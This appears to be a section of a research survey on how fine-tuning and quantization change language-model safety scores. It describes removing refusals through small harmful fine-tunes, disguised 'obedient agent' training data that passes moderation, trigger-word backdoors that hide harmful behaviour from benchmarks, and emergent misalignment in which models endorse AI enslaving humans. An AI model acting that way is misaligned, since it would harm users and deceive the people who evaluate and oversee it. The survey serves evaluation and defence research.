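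Refusal is also the easiest safety behaviour to study in this way. It often comes down to one choice near the start of a reply, it uses stock phrases, and a classifier can usually recognise it. Honesty has no standard opening, and a dishonest claim can appear in any sentence. An agent has to stay within its permissions at every step of a task, often when no one has asked it for anything harmful. *EvalSafetyGap* cites work that found signals for sycophancy inside some models and changed the behaviour by intervening on those signals, but the paper finds no location that is the same across models. A refusal direction in a chat model is therefore weak evidence about how that model's honesty or restraint is built.

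## What further fine-tuning does to safety scores

Most companies that fine-tune a model want it to follow a house style or answer questions about their products. Unlike people who suppress a refusal direction, they aren't trying to stop the model from refusing. Research since 2023 has found that the rest of the model's behaviour often changes anyway, though companies tend to assume it will stay the same.

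### Ten harmful examples, or none at all

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers, which cost less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 requests that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of replies with the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0% in five updates to the weights, and 50 examples raised it to 80.3%. The training and test requests didn't overlap, so the models had learned to comply with harmful requests in general.

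Screening the training data for harmful content doesn't prevent this. The researchers wrote another ten examples that gave the model a new identity as an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and showed it agreeing to harmless requests, such as writing something funny about cats. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. After ten passes through these examples, 87.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the prohibited requests received the worst rating, up from none before training with the same system prompt.

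Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions with helpful answers, also weakened safety, though neither was designed as an attack. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Dolly raised it by 19 and 12 points, respectively. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training only on helpfulness may have upset the balance between helpfulness and caution. Safety losses were larger with higher learning rates and smaller batches, which make the updates larger or less stable. The losses also varied by topic, with malware and fraud among the weaker categories.

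Fine-tuning can also be used to hide harmful behavior from a safety test. The same researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose requests ended in three trigger words and 100 examples of refusal without those words. On the ordinary test, only 4.2% of the model's responses were harmful, so a customer rerunning the benchmark would have seen almost nothing wrong. When the researchers added the trigger words, the share rose to 63.3%.

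### Narrow training that spreads

Fine-tuning can change more than refusal. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no explanation. When asked open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or recommending something illegal, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

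Training on the same insecure code didn't produce similar misalignment when the user in the examples asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore think the model generalised from the assistant's apparent intent. Other researchers have found the same kind of misalignment after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and several other kinds of narrowly harmful data.

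A refusal benchmark would largely miss the broader misalignment in models trained on insecure code, because these models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to comply with such requests didn't show the broader misalignment. At least in these experiments, a model could lose one kind of safe behaviour and keep the other, so a steady refusal rate after fine-tuning doesn't show that the rest of a model's behaviour is unchanged.

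One explanation, which Kaplan adopts, is that narrow harmful training wears away the good behaviour that post-training added. This can't fully explain the effect, because Betley and colleagues also trained base models on insecure code, and these gave misaligned answers even more often than their post-trained counterparts. The comparison is rough, though. The base models answered everything with code, so the researchers had to embed their questions in a web program, where insecure code and a misaligned answer can be hard to tell apart.

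Larger models seem more likely to lose alignment under further fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues report misaligned answers in about half of cases for GPT-4.1 and almost none for weaker recent models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares 13 models trained on insecure code, including DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion parameters, and finds a correlation of 0.67 between size and loss of alignment. Models above 200 billion parameters account for most of that correlation, and one 20-billion-parameter model moved slightly the other way. Thirteen models are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason not to treat experiments on small models, which make up most of this literature, as a worst case.

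### Losses that come from the measurement

The early studies established that fine-tuning can damage safety behaviour, but it is harder to say how much damage a particular fine-tune does. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, shows why. They fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. Four of the datasets had answers that a program could check, so the researchers could see whether the training had worked. They used four LoRA settings for each pair of model and dataset, for a total of 80 runs, and tested every run after each of five epochs, or passes through the data. The safety test used 1,840 harmful prompts from several benchmarks, and Llama Guard 3 judged the replies.

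Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two epochs and then fell. By the last epoch, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had started with harmful replies to 27% of the prompts, was safer. Only the smallest Llama model ended up less safe on average. Accuracy on the new task was usually highest after the last epoch, so a company would probably use that version. A study that stops after one epoch, as the Alpaca and Dolly experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 did by default, may measure the model when it is close to its most harmful. The researchers don't know why safety recovers.

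Some apparent losses of safety were scoring errors. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and its training answers are single letters. After training on it, models often answered safety prompts with a single letter too. A reply of "C" to a request for bomb instructions contains no harmful information, but Llama Guard marked many such replies as unsafe, probably because its training data included nothing like them. For the most accurate version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on ARC, the measured rate of harmful replies rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, and these errors may explain much of the increase. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the coherence of replies alongside their safety.

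The result also depended on the benchmark. After fine-tuning on school maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on prompts drawn from BeaverTails, although the same classifier judged both. When the smallest Llama model was trained on Alpaca, harmful replies became less common between the first and last epochs, while compliance with harmful requests became more common. Both can happen because compliance can include vague or harmless answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that even the randomness setting used to generate replies can change the result.

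These errors don't show that safety survives fine-tuning, because they can run in either direction. For example, a model that answers everything with one letter could get a perfect safety score from a judge that looks for harmful detail. But a reported rise of a few points after harmless fine-tuning is weak evidence until someone has read the replies and tried another benchmark.

### Which fine-tunes weaken refusal

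How much fine-tuning weakens refusal seems to depend heavily on the type of data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a larger comparison, with seven chat models and three random seeds for each dataset (the seed determines chance features of training, such as the order of the examples). Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA fine-tunes, Dolly in 18 of 21 and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. The median increases in compliance with harmful requests were 22, 22 and 15 points respectively. Data for specific tasks mostly changed compliance by only a few points, except in one OLMo model, where school maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points.

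This pattern makes sense if general instruction data teaches a model to answer every request helpfully, while training on one task teaches it something narrower. But it doesn't fit some earlier work, reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, that identified maths formats, lists and bullet points as the most damaging kinds of harmless data. Differences between models may explain part of the conflict.

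Updating all the weights was worse than using LoRA, and left models complying with 41% to 84% of harmful requests. Fine-tunes that differed only in their random seed had compliance rates a median of 5 percentage points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. A company that tests one fine-tuned model therefore can't assume that a second model made with the same recipe will behave the same way.

These are laboratory fine-tunes, and there is less evidence on models released for use. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical versions had fewer safety violations in seven pairs, and the average difference was 3.4 points in their favour, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.451). UltraMedical models did better than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM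 and Aloe models did worse. MedGemma did worse at 4 billion parameters and better at 27 billion. A small average difference can therefore hide real damage in particular models. The makers of these models may also have added safety data or changed the training in other ways, so the comparison shows how the released models differ, not the effect of medical training alone.

Surveys of public fine-tunes can also have unrepresentative samples. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines models with 1 to 2 billion parameters from Hugging Face, a site where people share model weights. Its sample favours popular, well-documented fine-tunes and includes some whose makers deliberately removed refusal or trained on harmful data. This suits a test of a repair method, but an ordinary business couldn't tell from the average what to expect. Many commercial fine-tunes are private, so outsiders can't sample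 them.

### How large a change a test can detect

To interpret a three-point drop in a model's safety score after fine-tuning, an evaluator needs to know how much the score would have moved if nothing had changed. Kaplan set out to measure this directly in Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't.

The study has three batteries of prompts. The first, on self-interest, tests whether the model declines options that would give it more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. The second tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. The first two each have 30 questions in six wordings. The third consists of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. Another language model classifies the replies, and the score is the percentage it classifies as aligned.

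As a null test, each version of a model answered every question twice, so the true difference between its two self-interest scores was zero. Across 40 versions, the two scores typically differed by about three points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, and the classifier contributed only 2% to 16%. Asking more questions would therefore have improved precision much more than using a better classifier.

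Kaplan then calculates the minimum detectable drift, the smallest true change that the test would detect 80% of the time. A measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant at the 5% level. If the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, random error would put the measurement below that threshold half the time. Raising the detection rate to 80% requires a true change 0.84 standard errors larger, so the minimum detectable drift is 2.8 standard errors.

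In one comparison with reasoning switched off, the minimum detectable drift on self-interest was 8.0 points, so the standard error was 8.0/2.8, or about 2.9 points. Detecting a drift of 4.0 points would require halving the standard error, which takes 120 questions instead of 30 because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Adding more wordings of the same 30 questions would help much less.

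The harmful-request battery is far less precise. In the same comparison, it could detect only a drift of at least 21.7 points. By the same arithmetic, detecting a five-point drift would take 35 × (21.7/5)², or about 660 questions, which is more than HarmBench contains. Across the comparisons that Kaplan lists, the battery's threshold ranged from 11 to 23 points, so a result of "no detectable change in refusal" could hide a fairly serious loss.

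The problem is worse for rare behaviour. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Many studies of emergent misalignment sample the same eight questions repeatedly, which doesn't provide 4,000 independent observations. The 20% rate in GPT-4o is far too large to be explained by sampling error, but reported differences of a fraction of a percentage point in smaller models are often very weak evidence of a real difference.

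### Known doses of harmful advice

To check that the test could detect a real change, Kaplan created changes of known strength by varying only the share of subtly harmful answers in training sets of 6,000 medical questions. The comparison model trained on the same questions with only correct answers. Because every model had the same amount of further training, a clear difference from the comparison model points to the harmful answers. Most of the earlier experiments had no such comparison.

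| Share of harmful training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in self-interest score, Qwen with reasoning (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in self-interest score, Qwen without reasoning (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

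With reasoning on, its usual setting, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers differed by only 1.2 points from the one trained on correct advice, with a 90% interval within three points either way. It would have passed a standard test in that setting. When Kaplan switched reasoning off without changing the weights, the difference was 30.4 points. Llama, which has no reasoning phase, fell by 18.6 points when trained on the same share of harmful answers.

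A short stretch of reasoning removed most of the difference. In a separate run at the 75% dose, without reasoning, the self-interest score was 21 points lower than the comparison model's. With 256 tokens of reasoning, it was only 5 points lower, even though that limit usually cut the reasoning off before it finished. This matters because operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money.

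Harmful examples of the kind that changed the model's behaviour through fine-tuning did not have that effect when placed in the prompt. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, written as though the unmodified Qwen model had given the answers itself. The model's self-interest score stayed within a point of its score when the exchanges contained correct answers, and it gave no harmful medical answers, though it sometimes reasoned until it ran out of tokens.

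The harmful-request results are less clear. With reasoning on, the unmodified Qwen model refused 87.1% of the requests, the model trained on correct advice refused 78.6%, and the model trained entirely on harmful advice refused 62.3%. The drop after training on correct advice was within the noise, but it was 31 points with reasoning off, and Llama's was 19 points. Those comparisons weren't part of the original plan, and the set of requests is small. Still, they are consistent with the earlier work on harmless data, and they suggest that training on correct medical advice can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests without making it more self-interested.

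An overall score could hide changes of this kind. In a preliminary run with seven types of behaviour, the fully harmful fine-tune moved the combined score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, even though self-interest, measured alone, worsened by about 18 points.

### Whether reasoning hides the change or corrects it

Kaplan mostly describes these results as a changed disposition that reasoning hides. The internal evidence partly supports this. Readings of the activations along a direction associated with power-seeking moved steadily with the dose and had reached 71% of their full shift at the 75% dose, just as the behaviour without reasoning had. However, training on correct advice moved the same reading about twice as far as the harmful content moved it further, and did so without making the model's behaviour less aligned. The reading evidently also responds to other effects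 of fine-tuning.

Another interpretation is that harmful fine-tuning changed the model's quick answers, but when the model reasons through a question, it still reaches the conclusion its developer trained it to reach. The written reasoning fits this fairly well, since it was about as aligned as the answers, and misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in under 2% of cases. If the model had been deliberately hiding a bad intention, we might expect more such cases, though a classifier reading the end of the reasoning is a crude check.

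The cause may also be more mechanical, because the training examples contained no reasoning and so may have changed mainly how the model answers directly. Kaplan replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. At the 75% dose, the loss on self-interest was 23 points with no reasoning, 15 with filler, and 5 with the model's own reasoning. If that holds up, part of the benefit comes from merely having a reasoning phase. But only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically clear. Fine-tuning on harmful answers that include reasoning would be a more direct test, which the study didn't run.

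These accounts can be reconciled, because the model behaves well with reasoning and badly without it. The evidence doesn't show that the answers without reasoning reveal its real disposition and the others disguise it. A company that always leaves reasoning on would get the good answers, but a later change to save money could turn it off, so it is sensible to test both ways. It is unknown whether reasoning protects larger models to the same extent. An earlier study that Kaplan cites found misaligned answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning on, but it had trained that model only on entirely harmful data, and the smaller model also failed when trained on entirely harmful data.

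### Why a little training can undo a lot

Part of the reason is that safety training made its largest changes to the opening words of the reply. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that a model tends to return to what it learned from its largest body of data, a tendency they call elasticity.

Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has learned from a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset, and someone then adds a still smaller dataset. The theory predicts that the model's fit to both older datasets gets worse, by amounts that are inversely proportional to their sizes:

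F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKL(i)

|Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, and ΔKL(i) is the change in the divergence between the model's predictions and that dataset. The product F is the same for every dataset, just as two springs joined end to end feel the same force while the weaker one stretches further. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the same disturbance damages the fit to the alignment data 1,000 times as much.

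This result depends on strong assumptions. Ji and colleagues represent every dataset as a tree of binary tokens, and assume that a model learns the tree perfectly down to a certain depth and that the probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few replies are very common and most are rare. They call the last assumption the theory's main limitation. A bigger concern is that the theorem describes a model compressing all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another, and whoever fine-tunes the model later usually has none of the earlier data. Training order, learning rate and number of epochs all affect the outcome, but the formula includes only dataset sizes. The 1,000-fold figure is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

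The experiments support a weaker claim. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe replies started out safer but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. It was also steeper in larger Qwen models (up to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. These results give reason to doubt that more safety examples of the same kind will make refusal last.

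Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, provide a modest test of the direction in which fine-tuning moves a model. They sorted the harmless examples in Dolly by the size of the gradient each produced and trained models on different groups of 3,000. Training on the examples with the largest gradients moved the models closer to their base versions and raised the success rate of attacks on a Qwen model from 2.1% to 18.4%. Examples with middling gradients raised it to only 5.8%. This is what elasticity predicts, but the evidence is correlational.

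### Misaligned models spring back too

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) defines an alignment score as the probability that a model's reply is aligned, and derives how one small step of fine-tuning changes it. The change depends on a driving force, which comes from the new training data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current predictions and works against whichever state the model is in, aligned or misaligned. On this account, safety training is not at a permanent disadvantage, as it would be if models were simply returning to their pretraining.

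In a simplified case that ignores how training on one example affects others, the rebound force at one token is

−p₊ × Σa² + p₋ × Σb²

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of an eventual aligned and misaligned reply, and a and b are the probabilities of each next token within those two groups. The sums measure how narrow each group is. Suppose a model is 95% likely to reply safely and all its safe replies begin with the same token, while its unsafe replies begin with any of ten equally likely tokens. The sums are 1 and 0.1, and the force is −0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about −0.95. If the safe replies were also spread evenly over ten openings, it would be −0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1, or −0.09. The stereotyped refusals would be under about ten times as much pressure to give way.

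Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safety data, ranging from a fixed refusal template to replies in varied styles. Models trained on the narrower sets reached lower safety scores and then lost their safety faster, even when the later training used only Alpaca. They also trained models on misaligned replies and then on harmless ones, and the misalignment largely disappeared within a few steps. Behaviour added by a short fine-tune may therefore generally be easy to undo, whether it is good or bad.

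They also found that safety training still affects a model after its safety score has fallen. They made models safe, trained the safety away until the score was back near its starting point, and then repeated the original safety training. The longer the first round had been, the faster safety returned when the training was repeated. Two models with the same poor safety score could therefore differ in how quickly they would become safe again. Misalignment had a similar lasting effect, so a repaired model may be easier to corrupt a second time.

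The mathematics assumes that the way training on one example affects other predictions stays fairly stable, which is plausible for short fine-tunes but doubtful for long ones. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies. The experiments started from base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters that had received brief instruction training, so their safety training was much lighter than a commercial model's. The researchers couldn't measure the two forces directly, and present their experiments as consistent with the theory.

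### What a loss after fine-tuning says about the original

A model may have had a disposition to refuse even if fine-tuning on ten examples can remove it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the scores before and after it describe different networks. A lower second score shows that the behaviour could be lost, but by itself it is little evidence of how widely the original model would have refused.

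The Qwen models could write coherent paragraphs until researchers trained them on multiple-choice questions, after which they often answered open questions with a single letter. Their earlier ability was real, but fine-tuning had overwritten a broad, reliable habit with a narrow one. It can presumably do the same to a broad, reliable habit of refusing, so a model that refuses less after fine-tuning may still have had such a habit before.

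*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* reports that after harmless training had weakened refusal, a simple classifier could still identify harmful requests from the model's activations. This extends the earlier finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Along with the faster recovery in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, it suggests that fine-tuning often breaks the link between recognising harm and declining to help but leaves much of the rest in place, though it is still a weakness that the link breaks easily.

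Fragility does count against the stronger form of the disposition reading, which predicts that harmless fine-tuning will damage refusal no more than other abilities. That prediction is hard to maintain for general instruction data, because refusal regularly declines after training on Alpaca and Dolly, which contain nothing aimed at refusal. It is easier to maintain for task-specific training, which usually causes only small changes. As with the refusal direction, we still lack a fair comparison with other trained habits, in this case after the same fine-tune and on a test precise enough to detect a loss of five points. If those habits were just as fragile, the losses would be better evidence about fine-tuning than about safety.

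For a company that fine-tunes a model, the published score is at best a starting point. The company needs to compare the original model with its own fine-tuned version and, if it doubts part of its data, to compare fine-tunes with and without that part. A company that uses the model unmodified has much less reason to worry about these results, because nobody has changed the weights that produced the score.

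## What quantization does to safety scores

People who run a language model on a laptop or phone usually run a quantized copy, often made by a third party, but the published safety score is normally for the original. Quantization is also a useful test of whether safety scores measure durable dispositions, because it changes nearly every weight by rounding it, without training the model on anything. When refusal weakens after fine-tuning, the new examples may have taught the model to comply, but that can't explain weaker refusal after quantization.

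### Rounding a weight to four bits

Four bits can distinguish 16 values. A common method takes 64 neighbouring weights at a time and spaces 16 allowed values evenly from the smallest weight to the largest, so the step between them is the range divided by 15. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. The range is 0.75, the step is 0.05, and each weight moves to the nearest allowed value:

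| Original weight | Stored value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.07 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

No rounding error can exceed half a step, or 0.025. With 8 bits there are 256 allowed values, and the largest possible error is about 0.0015. One unusually large weight makes rounding coarser for its whole group. If the largest weight were 1.20 instead of 0.45, the step would double to 0.10.

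*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured the combined size of these errors at about 9% of the overall size of a typical weight matrix in two 3-billion-parameter models. Other methods round differently. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to help choose the stored values. GGUF, the llama.cpp file format, comes in a range of precisions, such as Q4_K_M, which takes about five bits per weight.

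### Good text and lost refusals

A company might skip safety tests on a quantized model if it still writes well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Its quality measures included BERTScore, which compares a reply with a reference answer. In nine combinations, text quality held steady or improved while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points.

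Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. The other two were GGUF copies at the lowest precisions, nominally two and three bits. For GGUF copies at Q4_K_M or higher precision, the refusal rate measured by the judge model changed by no more than 2.7 points. Kadadekar also had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the first judge's on 90% of them, and none of the nine combinations changed category.

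The largest losses should be read with some caution. The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B lost 68 points of refusal while its BERTScore rose by 8.5. Rounding rarely improves a model that much, so something else may have differed between the versions. Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies through one program and made the other copies with two different ones, and a difference in how the software formats prompts could affect both quality and refusal. The size of a loss also depended on the scorer. The three-bit copy of the same model lost 13.6 points on the study's direct measure, but the largest change in the judge's scores for any model in that format was 8.2 points, below the ten-point threshold for the dangerous category.

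Kadadekar then compared the refusal directions in the AWQ and GPTQ copies with those in the originals. Their cosine similarity was above 0.97, an angle of about 14 degrees at most, and it was no lower in copies that had lost many refusals than in the rest. A copy could therefore keep its refusal direction nearly unchanged and still lose many refusals. This is possible because cosine similarity compares only where two directions point. It doesn't measure how far a harmful request pushes the activations along the direction, or whether later layers still turn that push into a refusal.

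Quantized copies that lost more refusals also tended to open their refusals in more varied ways (absolute correlation 0.78), which fits the evidence that refusal in many chat models depends on a few stock opening words. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. But this was equally true in copies that kept refusing, so it doesn't explain which copies failed.

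### Three small models, compared prompt by prompt

Kaya's study is narrower and better controlled. It compares three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with their quantized copies. Each model and its copy answered the same prompts, always choosing the most likely next token, and a judge model labelled the replies. Kaya counted the prompts on which only the original complied and those on which only the copy did. The difference between these counts, divided by the number of prompts, is the shift in the compliance rate.

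In the "forced start" setting, Kaya sent 562 harmful requests and prefilled each reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer from an abliterated copy of the same model. In the "free start" setting, the model began its own replies to 400 jailbreak prompts.

Kaya first tested 8-bit copies as a null test, since they predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. Most of their forced-start replies still differed in wording from the originals', and the judge's label changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1% for Llama and 3.0% for Qwen3-4B. These changes nearly cancelled out, so no model's rate moved by more than 1.2 points. Rerunning the unchanged originals gave identical text, so the differences came from the tiny rounding errors in the copies. A rounding error can change an early token, and the rest of the reply depends on that token. A report that quantization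 "flipped" 10% of a model's answers is therefore not evidence that the model became less safe.

Quantizing Qwen2.5-3B to 4 bits made it easier to push into harmful continuations. The rate of harmful replies rose 6.2 points, from 18.0% to 24.2%. Of the 562 prompts, 68 drew a harmful reply only from the 4-bit copy and 33 only from the original. Llama's 4-bit copy showed no change with a forced start. With a free start, it complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, a drop of 10.3 points (95% interval 6.2 to 14.0). Qwen3-4B showed no clear shift in either setting.

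Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without knowing which version of the model wrote each reply, and estimated a much larger rise of 19.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B. One likely reason is that replies stopped at 128 tokens, and Kaya counted those that had clearly begun to comply, while the judge tended to count only those that already contained harmful content. The interval is very wide, from 6.0 to 33.4 points, so the size of the rise is much less certain than its direction. Only 25 hand-labelled pairs represent the 393 prompts on which the judge found no harm in either reply, so a single pair can move the estimate by 2.8 points.

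Llama's quantized copy refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, while its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests barely changed, so it hadn't simply become safer. It seems to have become more sensitive to the jailbreak style, though Kaya hadn't planned that comparison in advance.

A smaller audit could easily have been misleading about Qwen3-4B. On a first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit copy complied 10 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

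### Mirrored, shuffled and scaled errors

A 4-bit copy differs from its original by a particular pattern of errors. Llama might have become more cautious because of that pattern, or because any errors of that size would have the same effect. To find out which, Kaya gave the two models that had shifted artificial errors of the same overall size. Three copies of each had the real errors shuffled within every group of 64 weights, and three had random errors instead. A mirror copy had the sign of every error reversed, so a weight of 0.12 that rounding had lowered to 0.10 would rise to 0.14. Kaya also halved and doubled the real errors.

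| Errors added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors, sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Real errors, halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real errors (the 4-bit copy) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real errors, doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Average of six shuffled or random copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The shuffled and random copies averaged close to zero, while the effect of the real errors grew almost in proportion to their size. A simple approximation accounts for both results. If the errors are small enough for their effects to add up, then

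change in compliance ≈ a × Σ gᵢeᵢ,

where eᵢ is the rounding error in weight i, gᵢ is how strongly compliance responds to that weight, and a is the scale of the errors (1 for the real copy, −1 for the mirror). Doubling a doubles the change, and reversing its sign reverses the change. When the errors are random, each term is as likely to be positive as negative, so the average over many random copies is zero. The mirror copies fit only roughly. Both moved in the predicted direction but by less than the approximation implies, and neither result was significant by itself.

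This design separates the effect of the errors' pattern from the effect of their size. The results make it unlikely that every disturbance this large pushes Qwen2.5-3B toward compliance or Llama toward caution. They don't show that rounding errors are special, because random copies can each shift in their own direction and still average zero. Some copies clearly did shift, with one shuffled Llama copy complying with 7.3 points fewer jailbreaks and one random copy with 6.5 points more. The three shuffled Llama copies averaged a drop of 4.8 points, nearly half the drop from actual quantization, so how the errors are spread across the network may matter as well as their exact arrangement, but six artificial copies per model are too few to tell.

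Text quality was again a poor predictor of the shift in safety scores. With the errors halved, Llama predicted ordinary replies almost as well as the original, but its jailbreak compliance rate was already 5.8 points lower. The number of bits didn't predict the shift either. An AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by 4.8 points, much like the default 4-bit copy, but an AWQ copy of Llama didn't shift. Q4_K_M shifted neither model, while another format with the same five bits per weight shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4.1 points.

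Kaya also measured how far the activations had moved along the refusal direction, which the cosine leaves out. In the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, they had moved away from refusal, as its behaviour would suggest. But a copy with random errors had moved almost as far without becoming more compliant, and the 4-bit copy moved even further in the free start, where its behaviour didn't change. Movement matched behaviour a little better in Llama, with a correlation of −0.54 across 14 copies, but the copy with doubled errors had the largest change in behaviour and moved in the opposite direction from the one expected. Measuring the direction or the position along it can't replace testing how the copy behaves.

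### When a broken model looks unsafe

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested whether quantization affects all of a model's abilities equally. They gave Qwen3-4B and its quantized copies 300 prompts from each of four benchmarks, and another language model judged the replies. The paper gives no margins of error, but they can be calculated from the rates and the number of prompts by treating the two sets of replies as independent.

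| What the benchmark measures | Original | 4-bit copy | Change (points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going along with deception (DeceptionBench) | 42.7% | 53.7% | +11.0 | ±7.9 |
| Complying with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 14.7% | 19.0% | +4.3 | ±6.0 |
| Succeeding at ordinary user requests (WildChat) | 66.0% | 57.7% | −8.3 | ±7.7 |
| Following explicit instructions (InFoBench) | 83.3% | 82.3% | −1.0 | ±6.0 |

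The rise in harmful compliance is within the margin of error, and so is every change in the 8-bit and AWQ copies. The rise in deception is larger than chance would usually produce, but it is the biggest of 12 comparisons and would narrowly fail a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Comparing the replies prompt by prompt, as Kaya did, would probably have given smaller margins. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that safeguards degrade unevenly. Their figures don't establish that safeguards degrade more than usefulness, since success at ordinary requests fell by nearly as much as deception rose.

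The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's measured compliance with harmful requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6% at 4 bits, but the model had largely stopped working. Its score on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, and 42% of its replies to the harmful requests were incoherent, up from 3.1%. (A reply counted as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats.) When asked for an insult, it got stuck in a loop about not "insinuating" anyone. Since 77.6% of replies counted as compliance and 42% were incoherent, at least 19.6% must have been both. That is nearly the whole 20.9-point rise, so the result is very weak evidence that the model became more willing to help with harm.

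### Rounding the model's working memory

Operators can also quantize the cache that a model builds while it runs. The cache holds intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token the model has read or written, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. It takes up a lot of memory in a long conversation, and storing it with fewer bits reduces memory use without changing the weights.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) measured the share of original refusals that turned into compliance in 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. This measure doesn't capture shifts toward more refusal. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3%. Gemma-2-9B largely kept its refusals at 3 bits but lost 91.8% at 2 bits.

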